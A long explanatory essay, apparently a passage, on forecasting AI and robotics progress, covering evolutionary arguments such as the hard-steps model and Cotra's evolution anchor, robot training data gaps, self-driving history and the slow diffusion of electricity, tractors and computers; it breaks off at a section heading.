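Training data is another likely reason. People have written down enormous amounts of reasoning, from textbooks to arguments on the internet, but they have rarely recorded the details of physical skills, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass.

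Practicing physical skills in simulation also takes more computation. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that programs such as theorem provers work in abstract worlds that take little computation to simulate. A physically realistic world takes far more, whereas animals had the real one and didn't need a simulation.

These factors explain the exceptions better than evolutionary age does. Vision is ancient, but the internet supplied millions of photographs, and people could label them and check a program's answers. Legal strategy is recent and lawyers have written a great deal about it, but it remains hard to automate because it is hard to check whether a strategy is good.

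Moravec may still have been partly right, because a skill's age could be one reason data on it is scarce. He described our knowledge of how to see and move as mostly unconscious, and people can't write down what they don't know they are doing. But in that case the obstacle is the missing data, which engineers can collect with cameras and sensors. The time this takes depends little on how long the skill took to evolve.

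### What a billion years of evolution measures

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, whether or not they are clever. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this slows the evolution of intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of selection acts on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that is better than any small variation on it but much worse than a very different one.

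Engineers can avoid much of the waste in evolution. They can reward intelligence directly, give a system gradually harder problems and abandon a bad design altogether. Because their machines run on electricity, engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell.

Engineers can copy what evolution produced. Artificial neural networks are loosely based on the brain, and language models learn from text written by people, whose brains have already evolved. The time an ability took to evolve is therefore a poor guide to how long engineers will need to build it.

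Some people draw a much more optimistic conclusion from evolution. Moravec argued that animal intelligence should give engineers confidence that machines can be intelligent, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that if a blind process like evolution could produce human intelligence, people can probably do so too, and before long.

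Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of this argument. In one, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it by some method. In the other, engineers could repeat evolution on fast enough computers. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

We can't infer from our own evolution alone whether intelligence evolves easily, because we could not have observed any other outcome. Evolution might eventually produce intelligence as good as ours on most planets with life, or on only one in $10^{1000}$. In both cases, everyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. This is called an observation selection effect.

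Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Someone in that group is certain to be in the first ten rooms after heads but has only a 1% chance after tails, so the probability of heads is

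$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 99\%.$$

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that more people exist. Before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing a low number exactly cancels this, so the chance of heads is 50%.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers like us would then exist. It would favour this view even if all the biological evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one. It also implies that anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist. Because the assumption can override almost any evidence, it is an unreliable basis for a forecast about AI.

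Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that our existence did not guarantee. One kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from us. For example, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

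We would exist whether or not octopuses were intelligent, so their intelligence is evidence that evolving a fairly capable brain from a simple nervous system did not take extraordinary luck. It is weaker evidence about the earlier and later steps toward human intelligence. Octopuses and humans inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and that ancestor's nervous system may have taken a great deal of luck to evolve. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that could not be extended that far.

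### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took as long to appear on Earth as the Sun will keep shining steadily, to within a factor of about two. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it normally took about that long, the match would be a strange coincidence, since biology does not determine how long stars last. Carter concluded that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that Earth is one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

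Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) models evolution as a process that has to pass through several hard steps. It defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". In this model, most planets never complete even the first.

The economist Robin Hanson compares this to people trying to open a series of locks by trial and error within an hour. Some locks would normally take ten hours, others a hundred. Most people fail, but we hear only from those who succeed. For them, all the hard locks took about equally long. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take them a fraction of an hour, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time.

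If the model is right, then, the time a hard step took on Earth is almost no guide to how hard it was.

The model limits how many hard steps there were. The chance of completing $n$ of them within time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about a billion years, so humans appeared after about 80% of the available time. Intelligence would therefore appear at least this early on about $0.8^n$ of the planets where it evolves at all.

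| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | one in 5 billion |

Our history fits well with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. The model also spreads the steps fairly evenly over time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

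That is mildly encouraging for AI developers, and so are the most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Engineers can skip the first four, so intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe even if intelligence is fairly easy to build.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest that intelligent life took so long to evolve because conditions on Earth were not yet suitable, whereas Carter could think of no reason why an easy process should have taken so long.

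People need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, judging by the highest places where they live permanently. Earth's atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the planet's history. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so industry based on burning fuel also could not have developed until oxygen rose that high. Complex cells and animals needed less oxygen, but probably could not have evolved in the first half of Earth's history either.

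Each proposed hard step seems to have happened only once, which usually suggests that it was unlikely. Mills and colleagues answer that other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or that the first to succeed may have prevented others from doing so. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the structures plants use for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, and if these had died out early enough, biologists would not know about this second case.

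The paper does not claim to have disproved Carter's model. In *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that the paper fails to explain why the big changes are so evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are about as long as the time Earth has left. Hard steps predict both. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if none of the steps was unlikely.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) combines the two ideas. Photosynthesis may have been very unlikely to evolve, and after it did, hundreds of millions of years passed before oxygen built up in the air. With about 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three, including the emergence of humans. Astronomers may eventually be able to test this. If Mills and colleagues are right, many old Earth-like planets should have oxygen in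 their atmospheres, whereas Watson expects almost none to.

AI forecasters don't need to wait for this question to be settled. If slow changes in the atmosphere caused the delay, the same delay wouldn't apply to computers, which don't need oxygen. If hard steps caused it, the time each step took doesn't show how hard it was. Evolution was also improving eyes and limbs all that time, as Moravec could reply, but vision had as long to improve as movement did, and computers still learned to recognise objects.

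### The evolution anchor

Another way to use evolution is to count computation instead of years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the world. She used several biological comparisons, or anchors, the largest of which was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans.

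Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation. Most of our ancestors were probably tiny, so Cotra assumed that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's. She assumed that $10^{21}$ were alive at any time and together performed $10^{25}$ operations per second, or about 10,000 each. A billion years is roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, so the total is

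$$10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \text{ operations.}$$

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, according to Epoch AI. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large. It would still be two trillion times as large as a secret run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

| Yearly growth in the largest training run | Years from Grok 4 to the evolution anchor |
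|---|---|
| 5 times, the trend since 2020 | 20 |
| 2.5 times, about the growth in newly installed chip capacity | 36 |
| 1.49 times, from cheaper computation alone | 83 |

AI developers have built systems that write software and prove theorems using far fewer than $10^{41}$ operations, so the anchor was far too high for those abilities. Cotra meant it as an upper bound and expected the true requirement to be many orders of magnitude lower.

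However, language models learn from human writing, so they start with some of the results of evolution and of thousands of years of culture. The gap therefore does not show that intelligence would be this easy to create from nothing. AI also has not matched everything evolution produced, and folding a shirt, for example, is still difficult for robots.

The estimate could also be too low for actually repeating evolution. Sempere objects that it counts only the animals' nervous systems, although a simulation would also need a world for them to live in. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier estimated that simulating all the neurons in a billion years of evolution within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ operations in total. They thought engineers could make the process far more efficient, but could not say whether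 by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which is too uncertain to produce a useful date.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method. He argues that brains and AI systems use computation too differently for us to estimate how much one needs from how much the other uses. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks counting operations seems more sensible only because we know less about how brains use them.

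Yudkowsky gives Moravec's own forecast as an example. In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010. They passed it by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky adds that if computing power were enough, the supercomputers of his own time should have been better at matching the vision and agility of a spider.

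In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and we can't learn the last two from biology. Researchers keep learning, so an estimate of the computing power needed will almost always be too high if it is based on the crudest known method. He says that around 2006 he dismissed an evolutionary estimate of about $10^{43}$ operations for this reason, long before anyone knew which better method would succeed.

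This is a convincing objection to treating $10^{41}$ as a best guess. It is a weaker objection to treating it as an upper bound, which can be useful even when it is much too high. If repeating evolution would be enough to produce human-level AI, and computers could one day do it, then human-level AI is possible in principle, though this doesn't show how soon it could happen.

Cotra's report as a whole has a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports its forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median now looks too late to many forecasters, as Yudkowsky expected. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which had little to do with biology. Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computation quite well, but expected better algorithms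 to make training only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the measured figure was about three times.

Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power, which counts both more computation and better use of it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over ten years, the measured rate would multiply it by 20 billion and the expected rate by less than 400,000. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its AGI forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

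Removing the evolution anchor makes much less difference. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Yudkowsky also expected some new approach to make such calculations obsolete, but that has not happened yet. Progress has come mostly from more computation and better algorithms for neural networks, which forecasters can measure without estimating how much computation evolution used.

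## Whether robots can advance as fast as software

Chatbots can write essays but robots struggle with housework, and a shortage of data seems to explain this better than evolution does. If so, the pace of robotics depends partly on how quickly developers can collect data or learn to manage with less. They also have to make robots reliable enough to use, and someone has to manufacture them.

### How a robot model learns

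A robot model usually starts as an AI model that can already interpret text and pictures. The American start-up Physical Intelligence built π0.7, released in April 2026, on an open Google model with four billion parameters (adjustable numbers). According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a smaller network of 860 million parameters produces the movements. The Google model supplies general knowledge, such as what a sweet potato looks like, but it wasn't trained on how hard to grip one.

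Developers teach robots to move mostly through demonstrations. A person operates the robot by remote control to repeat a task, such as folding a towel, hundreds of times. Cameras film the scene while the robot records the position of every joint. The model then learns to predict the operator's next movements from the images and the instruction for the task. Each hour of demonstrations occupies a robot and a skilled person for at least an hour, whereas developers could train language models on text that people had already put on the web for other reasons.

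Video is far more plentiful. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it. In a model from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, one part learns from video to predict what a scene will look like next, and another learns from robot recordings which movement would produce that change. But a flat video doesn't show exactly where a person's fingers are in three dimensions or how hard they press. *UniWAM* (2026) found that adding video of people to a small set of robot recordings made the robot perform worse.

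Simulated robots can practise faster than real time without breaking anything. Such training works well for walking, flying and backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because a grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

Real robots can also learn from their own attempts, including bad ones, if developers label how good and how fast each attempt was. When Physical Intelligence left such attempts out of the training data, π0.7 got worse at folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso. Practice on real robots provides accurate physical data, but it can't run faster than real time, and someone often has to reset the scene between attempts.

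### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large model that handles text and images. In August 2025, the largest set of remote-control demonstrations he knew of contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, a robot model with as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away.

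Goldberg doesn't expect it to take that long, because collection can speed up. The same year, the company Generalist AI reported more than 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. If the largest collection doubles every year from there, it will reach 100,000 years of recordings in about 12 years. If it grows tenfold every year, it will take three and a half years.

Working robots could collect much of this data. If 50,000 robots each worked eight hours a day, they would record 100,000 years of data in six years. But data from a robot that greets visitors would teach a model almost nothing about doing laundry. Physical Intelligence found that removing the most varied fifth of the training data for its π0.7 model hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

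Goldberg therefore recommends starting with narrow jobs and gradually adding similar ones. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted over 100 million packages. Conventional engineering, such as exact calculations of how an arm should move, made the machines reliable enough to sell, and the data then improved them. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on data or conventional engineering. Goldberg wants both for now, though he expects learning from data to win eventually.

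Nobody knows whether robots need 100,000 years of data. They can use a good deal of what models have already learned from the web, and much of the data those models were trained on has nothing to do with moving objects. The figure illustrates well how unusual the web is as a source of data, but it is a poor forecast of how much data robots will need.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, whose predictions of when driverless taxis would arrive were too cautious, thinks robots are also learning from the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued in September 2025 that human dexterity depends on touch, which video leaves out. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a demonstration at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her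 fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long.

Supporters of training robots on video point to speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which all improved dramatically once they had enough data. Brooks replies that each built on an older technology for recording the right information. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, cameras preserved the layout of a scene, and writing preserved language. Nobody has an equally good way to record touch and play it back. He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

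This is a convincing argument that video alone leaves out useful information, but weaker evidence that robots need anything like a human sense of touch. Brooks admits that language models astonished him because they learned to use language without the experience of the world that researchers had thought necessary.

He also cites the fifteen everyday chores in a proposed "robot Olympics" as examples of what humanoids can't do. Physical Intelligence has since attempted several, and its π0.7 model can make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. But such grippers can handle cloth without much sense of touch, so a better test of Brooks's argument would be one of his own examples: reaching into a bag's inner pocket and finding the right object without looking.

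Brooks has a stake in the outcome because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he isn't building humanoids.

### What more data achieves

AgiBot Research Team's *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that robots improve with data. The team tested its models ten times on each of 100 tasks, using scenes and objects that were absent from training. The models got no practice on the specific tasks.

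| Labelled data in the last stage of training | Success on the robot with the most data | Success on a robot with under 2% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot improved mostly through data from other machines, which suggests that developers don't have to start again with each new design. But on the first robot, each tenfold increase in data only about doubled the odds of success. If that continued, 90% success would take about 15,000 years of recordings, or about 1,200 years at the faster rate of the final step. These extrapolations are rough, partly because the models with more data could also train for longer.

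A developer who needs only one skill can collect data on that skill. Wiping and sweeping are similar movements, but the model succeeded in 77% of wiping attempts after 824 hours of relevant data and in only 3% of sweeping attempts after 65 hours. It had only 16 hours of data on zips, and AgiBot's models failed all 240 attempts to use one.

Physical Intelligence reports higher success rates, although its tasks are too different for a direct comparison. According to the technical paper *π0.7* (2026), the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training and 60 to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot. It succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of industrial arms it had never used for laundry. Ten experienced operators controlling the arms remotely, who were also new to folding shirts with them, succeeded 80.6%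 of the time, but people folding a shirt with their own hands hardly ever fail.

"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot that had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and completed only part of the job, but did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. The model had combined parts of its training in a new way, which is useful, but the task was not completely unfamiliar to it.

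Other studies also find steady improvement with data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which each tenfold increase in data, model size or compute cut robots' errors by about the same factor (a power law). Robots improved faster than models did on language tasks, but the survey warns that controlled studies are still rare. In *EgoScale* (2026), robots kept improving as their training data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people, with no sign of diminishing returns. However, most of this research aims to make robots more versatile, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a versatile robot can still be clumsy.

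Customers are beginning to use these models. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes an autonomous loader that fills dump trucks at a commercial site in Utah. According to Physical Intelligence, a company that packs orders says each new model has worked faster and more reliably, though the company still employs a remote team to step in. The business remains speculative. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that the start-up was seeking at least $1 billion from investors.

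### Robots at work in 2026

Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025.

Few of these robots do factory work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year:

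| Use | Share of humanoids |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) quotes a rival firm's finding that more than 70% of humanoids went to industrial and commercial users. Despite the apparent disagreement, this may be compatible with Counterpoint's result, because commercial use includes robots that dance in shopping centres. The categories in Counterpoint's table other than research and data add up to 70%.

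Guiding and other services produced most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's Chinese theme parks by the end of the year, and robots from another Chinese company, Galbot, now work in pharmacies as part of daily operations. Counterpoint says most use in factories and warehouses is still at the trial stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

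The totals also depend on what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, which makes walking robots, objects that AgiBot's figures include models with wheels. Brooks had predicted that makers would replace legs with wheels and still call the robots humanoids.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China installed 354,000 of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). That is about 7% growth a year after 2026, whereas the AI chip capacity that companies add each quarter has been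 growing about 150% a year.

### Why self-driving cars took so long

Driverless taxis have progressed further than any other robot in moving from research demonstrations to a large public service in an unpredictable environment. In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle drove about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, and six completed a mock city course with traffic in 2007.

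Self-driving looked like a nearly solved problem, and company leaders promised it would arrive soon. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Tesla had none by then, and Waymo had only just opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. In February 2026, Waymo said that it had provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, and was providing over 400,000 a week.

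Most of the delay came from rare events. A demonstration has to work once on a course its builders have prepared for, but a taxi service eventually meets a mattress on the motorway and a police officer waving cars through a red light. Showing that a car can handle such events also takes a great deal of driving. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower death rate, it would have to drive

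$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.2 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 250 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 11 years. Developers can learn sooner from injuries, which are much more common, but a major change to the software makes some of the old evidence less relevant.

Accidents caused further delays. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. In 2023 a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

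Companies also made the goal easier. Brooks points out that "self-driving" used to mean a car that needed no human help after someone chose a destination. Today's taxis have no driver, but people monitor them remotely and sometimes guide them. Waymo combines machine learning with conventional engineering, as Goldberg recommends.

Household robots could take less time to develop than self-driving cars, or more. A robot that drops a shirt does little harm, so a company can sell it while it is still unreliable and improve it in use. But a car mostly has to steer, brake, accelerate and avoid touching things, while a household robot has to touch almost everything, and every home is different.

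In a 2025 comparison that included driving and robot manipulation, METR found exponential trends outside software. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

If the time horizons of robots and software agents double at the same rate, robots stay behind by a fixed delay. For example, if robots can manage only tasks a thousandth as long as those software agents can, they are about ten doublings behind. That is three years if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and almost six if it doubles every seven months. If robots have a longer doubling time, the gap keeps growing. Time horizons are also usually measured at a 50% success rate, which makes them a poor guide to driving, where a car has to complete nearly every journey safely.

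### Whether better software could speed up hardware

Frontier models could speed up robotics by finding training methods that need less data, improving simulations and designing better parts. A method that needed a hundredth as much data would shrink Goldberg's gap from 100,000 years to 1,000. Companies can also send a better model to every compatible robot at once, so a large fleet could improve suddenly.

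*AI 2027* goes further, with a scenario in which robots build more robots in 2028. Almond, a San Francisco start-up, wants its two-armed robot, Axol, to build itself, and has made a modest start. After four days of work with Physical Intelligence's models, Axol could smooth the rough edges of spacers for its own assembly.

How fast such robots could multiply depends on how quickly they build and how soon they wear out. If each robot builds $b$ robots a year and lasts $L$ years on average, the number of robots doubles in

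$$\frac{\ln 2}{b - 1/L} \text{ years.}$$

| Robots each one builds per year | Doubling time if robots last 1 year | Doubling time if robots last 3 years | Doubling time if robots last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never doubles | 12.5 months | 9.2 months |
| 4 | 2.8 months | 2.3 months | 2.1 months |

Durability therefore matters most while production is slow. The formula assumes that nothing else runs short, but a shortage of motors, gears, batteries, chips or new factories could limit production.

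Robot costs may fall more slowly than computing costs. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's argument that engineers can't keep shrinking machines that have to lift real loads. Brooks thinks today's machines are perhaps four times as large as necessary, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter of what it is now. AI chips' performance per dollar improves roughly fourfold about every three and a half years. But Brooks's estimate leaves out savings from mass production, which could be large for machines that companies still make only in the tens of thousands.

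Hands are a particular problem. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. AI might design better ones in an afternoon, but engineers would still have to find out how long they last. Testing a finger for ten million grasps, at one every two seconds, takes almost eight months. Engineers can shorten the test by using heavier loads, if they know the finger will wear out in the same way.

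Walking robots also need safety tests because they can fall on people. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs about eight times as much, so its limbs carry about eight times as much energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks. He doesn't expect regulators to approve such robots for work among people until someone designs a safer way for them to walk.

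In a comment on Brooks's essay, someone who appears to speak for the humanoid maker Agility Robotics said factories can keep its robots in separate areas, as they do with other industrial robots. The commenter called two years, or late 2027, a conservative estimate for making one safe enough to leave those areas. That estimate covers only industrial sites. Brooks notes that a robot caring for an old person at home would have to support the person's weight and help them out of bed.

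## How earlier technologies spread, and how AI is spreading

An AI system or robot that works well changes little until people buy it and rearrange their work around it. Those who expect this to happen gradually cite electricity, which did little for the productivity of American factories for about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Those who expect acceleration cite household devices, which have spread faster with each generation. The two sides disagree partly about what to count, since a technology can reach almost everyone long before people do much of their work with it.

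### Why factories gained little from electricity at first

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, made electricity the standard comparison. David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and found a precedent in the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric light had reached only about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Each share took about two more decades to reach half.

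In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand close to a shaft, so owners spread them over several floors in buildings strong enough to support the shafts. A repair in one department could stop the whole factory.

The first electric motors in factories mostly replaced the engine and left everything else in place. Under this "group drive", one motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The large gains came from "unit drive", which put a small motor on every machine. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how this let owners put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and repair one department while the others kept running. Devine (1983), in *From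 Shafts to Wires*, concludes that getting more output from the same labour and capital mattered more than saving energy.

For about three decades before the 1920s, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew over 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause.

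Owners had good reasons to wait. Their steam-powered plants still worked, and electricity was expensive until regional utilities cut prices after 1914. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, adds that engineers saw the potential by 1900 but had to learn, one building at a time, how to design electric factories.

By David's estimate, the spread of electric motors accounts for about half of the 1920s acceleration in productivity. Higher wages also contributed. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than ten years earlier, which gave owners more reason to organise labour well.

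Some factories benefited from electricity before the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their output and productivity relative to those who did not. It links delays in electrification to a lack of transmission lines and finance. The 40 years therefore include time that many owners spent waiting for a power line or a loan, as well as time spent working out how to use motors.

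### Tractors, and when it pays to wait

Sometimes a technology spreads slowly because its early versions have shortcomings, not because buyers are slow to see its advantages. An inventor in Iowa built a working petrol tractor in 1892, but fewer than 4% of American farms had a tractor in 1920, 23% in 1940, and just under half in 1950. Early tractors could pull a plough but couldn't weed between rows of growing maize, so a farmer who bought one still had to feed horses. Manufacturers fixed such problems one at a time, introducing in the 1920s tractors that could straddle the rows and in the 1930s rubber tyres.

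In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri reproduced the slow spread of tractors with a simple model in which each farmer buys one as soon as it pays, so farmers needn't have been ignorant or stubborn to wait. Tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, remained competitive until farm wages rose.

Rapid progress in AI can slow adoption for a while where adoption means reorganising work, because firms may gain by waiting for better tools. Suppose it costs a firm $1 million to reorganise an office around AI, which would then save $400,000 a year. If better tools will cut the cost of the same reorganisation to $500,000 next year, waiting loses $400,000 in savings but avoids $500,000 in costs. The firm is $100,000 better off waiting, and it may face the same choice again a year later. This reasoning applies to retraining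 staff and rewriting procedures, but not to a monthly subscription, which a firm can cancel.

### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Figures in David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, imply that American output per hour grew about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972 but only 0.8% a year from 1988 to 1996, when firms were filling their offices with computers.

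David weighed three explanations: statisticians were measuring output badly, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the reorganisation takes decades. He favoured the last, but warned that no market mechanism guaranteed any gains. Growth did recover, to almost 3% a year, but only from about 1995 to 2004, and the recovery began some 25 years after the first microprocessor. If AI follows the pattern of computers, its boost to growth would come after a delay and might not last.

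Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined the first and last of these explanations in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm adopts a general-purpose technology, some of its staff stop making products and spend their time redesigning procedures, training colleagues and cleaning up data. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Take a firm of 100 people who each produce one unit a year:

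| Stage | People making products | Output in the statistics | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| During the redesign | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| After the redesign | 100 | 130 | 130 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% and then jumps by more than 60%, although the true gain is 30%. On a chart, the dip and rise look like a letter J. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that once they counted such hidden investment in computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

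People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing number. A firm that wastes a year on a useless AI project shows the same dip as one building something valuable, and only later output can distinguish them. The theory is a good reason to be patient with weak statistics for the first few years, but a much worse reason after fifteen years.

### How long inventions take to reach a country

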